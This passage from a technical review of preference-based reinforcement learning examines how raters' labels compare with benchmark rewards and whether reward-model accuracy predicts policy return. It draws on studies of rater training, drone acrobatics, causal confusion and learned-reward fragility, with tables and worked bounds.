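| New wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9, 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
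| New wording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New wording, tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Training had a clear effect within the same game, but the researchers describe the effect of rewording as small. The question meant to encourage change in expected return also had the significant side effect of moving people towards regret.

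The p-values for training and rewording probably overstate the evidence. The tests compare individual labels, but each group's labels came from only nine or ten people, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. The researchers used learning curves, rather than a statistical test, to judge the effect on policies.

Regret training may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method than people trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, since even untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

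### Does this change the rater instead of the model?

Getting people to answer in line with a reward model's assumptions seems backwards if the aim is for the model to learn what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the person's reward function unchanged and alter only how the person turns it into answers. They also argue that no question is neutral, and cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train a system.

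The question "Which path do you prefer?" is worth rewording because each rater has to decide whether to count what happens after the clip ends. A more precise question removes that ambiguity, and raters can still answer it sincerely.

The defence is weaker for training. A rater who has learned to add up only the reward inside a clip should prefer the car that is about to hit the wall. That label would fit the formula better but be weaker evidence of what the rater wants. Something similar happened in the original game, where people trained in partial return gave answers that followed the formula much more closely, but the learned rewards produced worse policies. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

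The experiments also can't show whether training leaves people's preferences unchanged in ordinary use, because every participant was trying to apply a reward function the researchers had taught them. Someone judging a robot's gait has no such function, and training could change what that person looks for. Agreement scores from trained and untrained raters therefore aren't comparable, since part of any increase may come from a change in the raters.

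### Opening a window

In online tests on control tasks, people have sometimes preferred behaviour that earns less benchmark reward. Cao and colleagues saw this when five volunteers labelled clips for the team's residual reward model on Meta-World's window-open task. Each volunteer read a description of the task, did a short practice round, and then chose between pairs of clips shown side by side. The researchers allowed ties but asked the volunteers to avoid them.

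Each run used 20 queries every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. Over five runs, the residual model learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The residual model's prior reward measured only the distance between the robot's hand and the object.

The screen also displayed each clip's total benchmark reward, to help with close pairs. In pairs like one that Cao and colleagues illustrate, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total. The researchers explain that a movement can earn a high reward and still look clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often volunteers disagreed with the benchmark. Seeing the totals can sway people towards the higher one, so the volunteers might have disagreed more often without the display.

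The disagreement did little visible harm here, possibly because Meta-World scores success rather than return. A robot that opens the window gets the same score whether it moves gracefully or clumsily.

### Acrobatic flight

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops, called powerloops, and measured how far a person's choices differed from those implied by a hand-made reward. That reward increases with speed along a target circle, and decreases when the drone leaves the circle's plane or is sent jerky commands.

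Their method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), uses five networks on this task and treats the spread of their predictions as uncertainty about the reward. For each clip, REC adds up the average predicted rewards to get a total $\mu$, and combines the spreads at each step into a standard deviation $\sigma$ for that total. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

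where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the totals differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both are 2, it falls to 0.64. A further term in the loss keeps the average spread near a fixed target, because the networks could otherwise become nearly identical.

REC also gives the policy a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages it to try behaviour that would be useful for raters to judge. Before each refit, REC tests the networks on the new labels and restarts the worst one from random weights.

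For the main results, a script labelled 1,000 pairs during training using the hand-made reward. Merk and colleagues added REC's parts one at a time to Preference PPO, an on-policy version of the 2017 method, and the table shows the best average return each method reached over three runs. They also tested the method on the Control Suite's walker.

| Method | Powerloop | Walker-walk |
|---|---|---|
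| PPO on the hand-made or benchmark reward | 432 | 931 |
| Preference PPO | 239 | 719 |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 281 | 778 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 154 | 829 |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 382 | 815 |

On the powerloop, REC reached 88.4% of the return from training on the hand-made reward, compared with 55.2% for Preference PPO. With three runs each and standard deviations of 81 for REC and 158 for Preference PPO, this gap could easily be due to chance. The labels came from the hand-made reward, so the percentages measure only how well each method recovered that reward.

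**Labels from a person.** One person then labelled clips for a separate run of REC. This person saw 1,064 pairs, answered "can't tell" on 64 of them, and spent 4 hours 43 minutes on labelling and training together. The hand-made reward never produced a tie. The person's valid answers compared with it as follows:

| Hand-made reward favours | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
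|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Leaving out ties, the person and the hand-made reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. With ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.21. A reward model that copied either one perfectly would therefore match the other on only 60.7% of the untied pairs.

The rater also designed the hand-made reward, so Merk and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects the limits of hand-made rewards rather than a rater's inexperience. In their view, people judge a whole manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and look, which are hard to express as a reward for each step. People also can't see some things the hand-made reward could measure, such as energy use, and their judgement depends on the camera angle.

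Some of the disagreement could still be noise. The person chose clip 1 in 519 of the 924 pairs without a tie. If the clips appeared in random order, that is more often than chance would explain, so a habit of choosing the first clip may have played a part. REC also picked some pairs because its networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are often close calls. Repeating some queries would have shown how often the person's answers changed.

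REC's learned reward is also a sum of predictions for each step. If people judge whole manoeuvres in a way that can't be broken down into steps, labels alone won't let REC capture their judgements.

The policy trained on the person's labels nevertheless flew powerloops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. The policies trained on the hand-made reward and on scripted labels did too, so the flights don't show which policy was best. With the same settings, a policy trained on human labels also learned to fly a vertical figure of eight. Nobody had written a reward for that manoeuvre, so there was no benchmark return to compare with, and the useful test was whether the drone flew what the person wanted.

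### How much agreement to expect

The 60.7% is close to the agreement in RIME's Hopper test, but people agreed with the benchmark more often in CLARIFY's walker-walk test, especially on pairs selected for clarity. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the task and the pairs, so no single figure can describe how well a benchmark reward matches human judgement.

In R4's offline study, people also gave different ratings to clips with similar benchmark returns. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have been responding to something the benchmark doesn't measure. A simulated rater that makes random mistakes reproduces only the inconsistency, because it reverses some labels without favoring graceful movements over clumsy ones.

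### Few tests on people

Merk and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning from comparisons has used only simulated benchmarks. Studies with human participants often had few of them, and some were involved in the research, as in the tests of QPA and the drone.

Raters from within a research team know what the system is supposed to learn, so they may label more consistently than other people or look for the features that the benchmark measures. The tests with five students in RIME and five volunteers in Cao and colleagues' study are more informative about ordinary use, though groups of five are too small to show how much raters differ.

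A basic check need not take long. At the speed of the novices in White and colleagues' study, one person could compare 300 pairs in about 35 minutes. If several people from outside the team and a script all labelled the same pairs, researchers could report how often people agreed with the benchmark and with each other.

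## Whether closer agreement raises return

Most attempts to improve a reward model assume that closer agreement with the rater leads to a better policy. Few experiments test this assumption, because researchers usually report the policy's return without the reward model's accuracy. The studies that report both give mixed results, and almost all of them use simulated raters. The link between agreement and return should be strongest with simulated raters, because they label clips using the same benchmark reward that is used to score the policy.

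### Reward distance and return in a maze

The clearest support comes from the experiments on EPIC, the distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on data from a script with access to the true reward. One learned to predict the true reward, and one learned from comparisons. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations while training a policy.

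The researchers then trained new policies on each finished reward, nine times in the original maze and nine times in a maze with the wall moved. The table shows average returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. The distances depend on which transitions the researchers sampled, and the table gives distances for transitions from a random policy and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

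| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random policy | EPIC distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct prediction | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
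| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two learned rewards closest to the true one produced good policies in both mazes, and the two AIRL rewards produced bad ones. Distance also rose and fell with lost return while the reward models were being trained, so the evidence isn't limited to the four finished models.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that distance from the true reward separates good rewards from bad ones than that it ranks the good ones correctly. In the changed maze, the reward learned from comparisons did better than the one learned by direct prediction, and even better than the true reward, although it was farther from the true reward than direct prediction was. Policies trained on Mirage, a hand-made reward with a false goal, failed even though Mirage was the closest of the five rewards to the true reward when distance was measured on the random policy's transitions.

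Gleave and colleagues also correlated the total rewards of whole episodes under the learned and true rewards. This is similar to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which correlates ranks instead of values. On random behaviour, converting their reported distances back into correlations gives 0.999 for the reward learned from comparisons, and 0.40 and −0.29 for the two AIRL rewards. On the expert's trajectories, the first figure drops to 0.74, probably because those trajectories are so alike that small errors make up much of the variation. The policy trained on that reward still did well. Mirage had a correlation of 0.94 on the mixture, but the policy trained on it did poorly.

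### Five online methods on three tasks

The PointMaze experiment used reward models that had finished training. For rewards that change during policy training, the best available figures come from Kharyal and colleagues, who calculated TAC for R4 and four other online methods on three of their Control Suite tasks. A script supplied the labels, and TAC compares each learned reward with the benchmark reward. The table lists these scores with each method's average final return.

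| Method | Walker-walk, TAC | Return | Cheetah-run, TAC | Return | Humanoid-stand, TAC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| Rating-based RL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

On walker-walk, the methods rank in the same order by TAC and by return. On cheetah-run, rating-based RL is last on both measures, but the order of the other four is reversed. R4's return there was 61% higher than PEBBLE's, although its TAC was 0.60 and PEBBLE's was 0.88. If there are no ties, those values correspond to pairwise accuracies of 80% and 94%. On humanoid-stand, R4 is first and PEBBLE second on both measures. The other three methods all had returns of about 5 out of a possible 1,000, so their order isn't meaningful.

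Comparing every two methods within each of the three tasks gives 30 pairs. The method with the higher TAC also had the higher return in 22 of them. Much of this agreement comes from rating-based RL, which usually did badly on both measures. Without it, the count is 11 out of 18, which is hardly better than chance.

Even where methods rank in the same order on agreement and return, the match doesn't show that agreement raised return. Kharyal and colleagues scored the learned rewards on trajectories from training, which differed between methods. A humanoid that learns to stand produces a mix of failures, partial successes and successes, which is easier to rank than the hundreds of nearly identical failures from one that never gets off the floor. R4's high TAC on humanoid-stand could therefore be partly a result of its high return.

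The labels may help explain R4's low TAC on cheetah-run. After the first 40 ratings, the script put every return between 600 and 800 in the same class, and R4's loss ignores order within a class. R4's final average of 748 is within that range. The reward model may have ranked fast runs poorly against each other while ranking them above slow ones. That would lower TAC considerably but might do little harm to the policy.

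Similarly, in QPA's navigation experiment, the reward model that trained the policy faster did not closely match the benchmark reward overall.

### High accuracy and poor policies

The strongest evidence against relying on accuracy comes from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), who looked for reward models that predict new labels well but train bad policies. They used Reacher and two tasks in which a simulated robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

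The researchers produced 324 trajectories for each task by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy. A script compared every pair, which gave 52,326 labels. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, so a reward model couldn't do well by memorising clips. All the feedback was offline. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Return under learned reward | Return under true reward | Success |
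|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

The fourth column shows that the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward on every task. The training algorithm had therefore succeeded in finding a policy with high learned reward, so policy training did not cause the bad policy's failure.

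Accuracy was high partly because many of the test pairs were easy to rank. The researchers generated trajectories with six levels of random action. If each level supplied the same number, 85% of the test pairs compared trajectories from different levels. In those pairs, the trajectory with fewer random actions would usually be clearly better.

### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

Tien and colleagues trace these failures to causal confusion. A reward model can predict the rater's choices from a feature that accompanies good behaviour in the labelled clips but isn't what makes it good. The model's predictions are right as long as the feature and good behaviour occur together.

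In the feeding task, the reward should depend on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to use the signed difference in position instead. Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. A simplified version of the two rewards gives these values:

| Spoon's position | $d$ | Correct reward, $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Learned reward, $-d$ |
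|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the mouth | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards rank all spoon positions in front of the mouth in the same order, but a policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the labelled data, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose this weight is 0.01 and the arm's speed in the labelled clips ranges from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the reward by at most 0.05 per step and seldom affects which clip has the higher total. If the policy learns to spin the arm at a speed of 500, speed alone adds 5 per step and outweighs everything else. The model had correctly ranked folding the arm below reaching the target, but the labelled data contained no clips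 of a folded arm spinning very fast.

Leaving irrelevant features such as joint speeds out of the reward model's input greatly improved the policy on Reacher. It made little difference on feeding, because the model misused a feature that the reward depends on. For itch scratching, even full information and perfect labels did not produce a good policy. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a signal for whether the robot had just scratched.

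### More labels, higher accuracy

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiments with smaller sets of labels and added Lunar Lander. Readers can therefore check whether return rises with accuracy on the same task. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then return under the true reward.

| Task | 780 labels | 7,140 labels | 52,326 labels | Return when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9%, −13.3 | 96.2%, −11.9 | 96.6%, −42.7 | −5.6 |
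| Feeding | 89.1%, −153.0 | 96.0%, −45.4 | 97.6%, −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, −56.6 | 91.8%, −68.0 | 92.8%, −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 92.1%, −5,496 | 93.7%, −6,272 | 94.3%, −747 | 178.6 |

The most accurate model produced the best policy on three of the four tasks. But none of the gains nearly closed the gap with the true reward, and on Reacher, return fell sharply even as accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

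HalfCheetah is an exception because the failure was in policy training, not in the reward model. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 97.1% to 99.3% and then 99.7%, while return rose from 1,627 to 2,968 and then fell to 1,237. The most accurate reward model gave a total reward of 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward. It scored the better policy higher, but training had failed to find that policy. Tien and colleagues expect that longer or better-tuned training would have fixed the problem. Comparing both policies under the learned reward helps to distinguish this kind of failure from a bad reward.

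Accuracy was an even poorer guide to policy quality when the labels contained mistakes. Reward models trained with two kinds of imperfect simulated rater matched or exceeded the test accuracy of those trained with an error-free script, but they produced much worse policies. In one comparison, models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on fewer labels.

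EPIC distance could mislead in the same way. On the feeding task, reward models trained with noisy labels were closer to the true reward than models trained with clean labels when the researchers measured distance on the labelled behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network was also closer than a smaller one on labelled behaviour (0.210 against 0.233) but farther on the policy's behaviour (0.707 against 0.598).

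Distance on the labelled behaviour did reveal one failure. When the feeding model couldn't observe the food, its distance rose from 0.165 to 0.684, and the trained policy succeeded only 4% of the time. Disagreement on familiar behaviour is a reliable warning when it is large, but gives little reassurance when it is small.

### Why training finds the errors

Policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates, even when that behaviour was rare in the labels.

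A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the difference between the learned reward and the true reward over the labelled behaviour. Suppose that neither the best policy for the true reward, $\pi^*$, nor the best policy for the learned reward, $\hat\pi$, visits any state and action more than $K$ times as often as the labelled data does. If $J$ is expected discounted return under the true reward and $\hat J$ is the same under the learned reward, then for both policies

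$$\lvert J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\rvert\leq\frac{K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The return lost by using the learned reward is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\left[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\right]+\left[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\right]+\left[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\right].$$

The middle term can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward. The other two are each at most $K\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most

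$$\frac{2K\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and an average error of 0.01, the limit is 2 if $K=1$ and 100 if $K=50$. If the trained policy goes somewhere the labels never covered, $K$ is infinite and a low average error gives no guarantee. Gleave and colleagues' bound for EPIC depends on coverage in the same way.

A policy can also suffer the greatest possible loss when the learned reward has low average error. Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 actions, the labels cover all of them equally, and true rewards range from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. The learned reward is exact for 999 actions but assigns the worst one a value just above 1. The average error is about 0.001, yet a policy that maximizes the learned reward always picks the worst action and earns 0 instead of 1. With a million actions, the average error would be a thousand times smaller and the loss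 would be the same.

Spreading the labels evenly over all transitions doesn't solve the problem either. Gleave and colleagues note that uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a small grid with 100 states and four actions. They recommend covering plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones.

Online feedback adds labels wherever the policy has gone, so it should have caught the spinning arm in Reacher. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues started with a reward model and a policy from the offline experiment and ran 50 rounds of online feedback. In each round, a script compared ten new trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with the earlier ones. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. A loop that starts from scratch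 or trains the reward model for longer between rounds might do better, but the test shows that adding fresh labels isn't always enough.

They also tried to keep the policy's behaviour near the labelled behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and subtracted a penalty when it could. This made the results worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well.

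Disagreement doesn't always lower return, however. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid that are 0.27 apart but have the same best policy if every move goes where the agent intends. If the agent can slip, one reward makes it worth taking a small penalty to stay away from a cliff, so the best policies differ. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, even a completely wrong reward doesn't lower return.

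### Perfect agreement and the wrong policy

Better coverage can't fix an error that comparisons of equal-length clips don't reveal, such as a constant added to every step's reward.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door. A short route takes four steps but knocks over a vase, which carries a 1-point penalty. A safe route takes six steps and has no penalty. The reward model has learned to give the true reward minus 1 at every step.

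| Route | Steps | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| Safe | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The policy learns to knock over the vase even though the model orders every pair of equal-length clips as the rater does. The model's accuracy is 100% and its TAC is 1, no matter how many clips the rater compares.

The constant matters here because the episode ends at the door. It can also matter on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. If every predicted reward were −1, an episode that ended in a fall after 20 steps would have a return of −20, and one that lasted 1,000 steps would have a return of −1,000, so the policy would learn to fall. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would reveal the error, and running every episode to full length would make it harmless.

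### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

An online reward model changes while the policy learns, and the policy needs good rewards only for the behaviour it currently produces. The policy's success therefore does not show that the final reward model could train another policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests this by freezing the final reward model and using it to train new policies from random weights.

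The researchers used HalfCheetah with 2,000 comparisons. A script answered them, making random errors as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. The researchers collected the comparisons in 50 rounds and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds. For each setting, they ran the process ten times and trained five new policies on each final reward model.

With more training between rounds, the original policy reached higher returns, but the new policies reached lower ones. This may be because most of the labelled clips showed fast running when training totalled 8 million steps, whereas with 1 million they covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly.

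Suppose the cheetah needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well. If it trains for 20,000 steps per round, 40 of the 50 rounds come before that point and supply 1,600 labels on slower behaviour. If it trains for 160,000 steps per round, only five rounds come before that point, and they supply 200 labels. The reward model in the second case has many labels for telling one fast run from another, but few for guiding an untrained cheetah from falling over to running. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't test it by rebalancing the labels.

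The AIRL results in PointMaze follow the same pattern. The policies trained alongside the two rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

Averaging several reward networks can improve the return of new policies trained on them. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original policies explored little of the outer room, and single networks sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new policies pursued these false rewards and earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. If the networks' errors in an unfamiliar state are independent, averaging five cuts the typical error by 55%, so a false reward is less likely to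 exceed the real ones. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so their returns did not reveal the benefit of averaging.

In a simpler grid, by contrast, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse.

Failures like these may not matter to someone who needs only the trained policy, but they do matter for interpreting experiments. Training a new policy on a frozen reward model is the obvious way to judge the reward model separately from the original policy's training. However, this test also requires the reward model to guide an untrained policy, which the final reward model in an online run doesn't have to do.

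### Selecting a model by accuracy or by return

Researchers try many settings and keep the best. With human raters there is no benchmark return, so they would naturally choose by accuracy on held-out labels. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, measured how much return is lost by choosing this way on three robot tasks in PyBullet, a physics simulator.

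They were testing a loss called Ada-Pref, which gives each labelled pair its own scale. If $\Delta$ is the preferred clip's predicted total minus the other's, the loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\tau\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}}+\rho\tau.$$

The software chooses $\tau$ for each pair within fixed limits, and the constant $\rho$ influences the choice. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 5. If raters would prefer one clip 60% of the time, training with cross-entropy pushes the gap between the predicted totals towards 0.41, while Ada-Pref, with a suitable $\rho$, pushes it towards 0.04. If they would prefer it 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6 with cross-entropy and 23 with Ada-Pref. Ada-Pref therefore mainly changes the sizes of the predicted differences and keeps the clips in the same order.

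A script labelled clips during policy training, and the researchers ran each method ten times. They chose the settings for the reward model and the policy once by the policy's return and once by the reward model's average accuracy on test pairs.

| Task | Loss | Chosen by return: accuracy | Return | Chosen by accuracy: accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cross-entropy | 89.1% | 2,724 | 89.4% | 2,621 |
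| HalfCheetah | Ada-Pref | 89.5% | 2,875 | 90.8% | 2,865 |
| Ant | Cross-entropy | 85.6% | 2,918 | 87.9% | 2,751 |
| Ant | Ada-Pref | 85.5% | 3,177 | 89.2% | 3,009 |
| Hopper | Cross-entropy | 92.1% | 1,325 | 93.2% | 745 |
| Hopper | Ada-Pref | 91.4% | 1,692 | 93.3% | 1,135 |

Choosing by accuracy necessarily gave a lower return in every row, because choosing by return picks the highest return available, so the size of the drop is more informative. Return fell by 6% or less on HalfCheetah and Ant, so accuracy was a reasonable guide there. On Hopper, return fell by 44% with cross-entropy and by 33% with Ada-Pref, while accuracy rose by one or two percentage points.

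These accuracies may not be comparable across settings. The test pairs came from each run's behaviour, so a setting that produced more varied or clumsier hopping would have produced easier pairs. The settings for policy training changed along with those for the reward model, so the most accurate reward model may have been paired with a badly tuned policy.

When the researchers selected for return, the Ada-Pref loss was slightly less accurate than cross-entropy on Ant and Hopper, but its returns were 9% and 28% higher. Something other than the order of the clips must explain the difference, most likely the sizes of the rewards. Soft-TAC targets agreement directly, but it did not meaningfully raise return on Hopper with human labels.

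### What an experiment would have to hold fixed

To show that closer agreement causes higher return, an experiment has to change only how well the reward model agrees with the rater. The policies being compared need the same training algorithm, settings, number of steps and starting weights, which rules out a joint search like the one Hong and colleagues used.

The labels are harder to hold fixed, because in an online run a different reward model produces different behaviour, and therefore different clips to label. One could record the clips and labels from a single run, fit both kinds of reward model to that record round by round, and train new policies on each series of models in the original order. Each new policy would then start with the early reward models, which avoids the problem with frozen rewards that McKinney and colleagues describe. But its behaviour would gradually move away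 from the recorded clips, so the full online loop would need a separate test.

Both reward models should use the same normalisation, and every episode should have the same length. Otherwise a difference in scale or a hidden constant offset in the reward could produce the gain.

Researchers need to measure agreement on the same held-out set of pairs for both groups, with separate scores for early behaviour, late behaviour and clips from both groups' final policies. Published results seldom allow this. The tests of STAR's margin, for example, included no accuracy figures.

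Another useful experiment would vary where the errors are while keeping their number the same. With a simulated rater, researchers could build two reward models that each order 95% of pairs correctly, one with its mistakes among early falls and the other among the best runs. If the second trained much worse policies, overall accuracy would be the wrong quantity to improve. Scoring every final policy under the learned reward as well, as Tien and colleagues did, would help show whether a poor policy came from a bad reward or from failed policy training.

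Such an experiment would need far more runs than the usual five. On walker-walk, R4 and QPA differed by 109 points of return, with standard deviations of 173 and 199 between runs. Detecting a difference that large with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 46 runs of each method. With human raters, that many runs would be expensive. Benchmark return would also no longer be the right score, so people who hadn't supplied the training labels could instead compare clips from the finished policies without knowing which reward model each policy was trained with.
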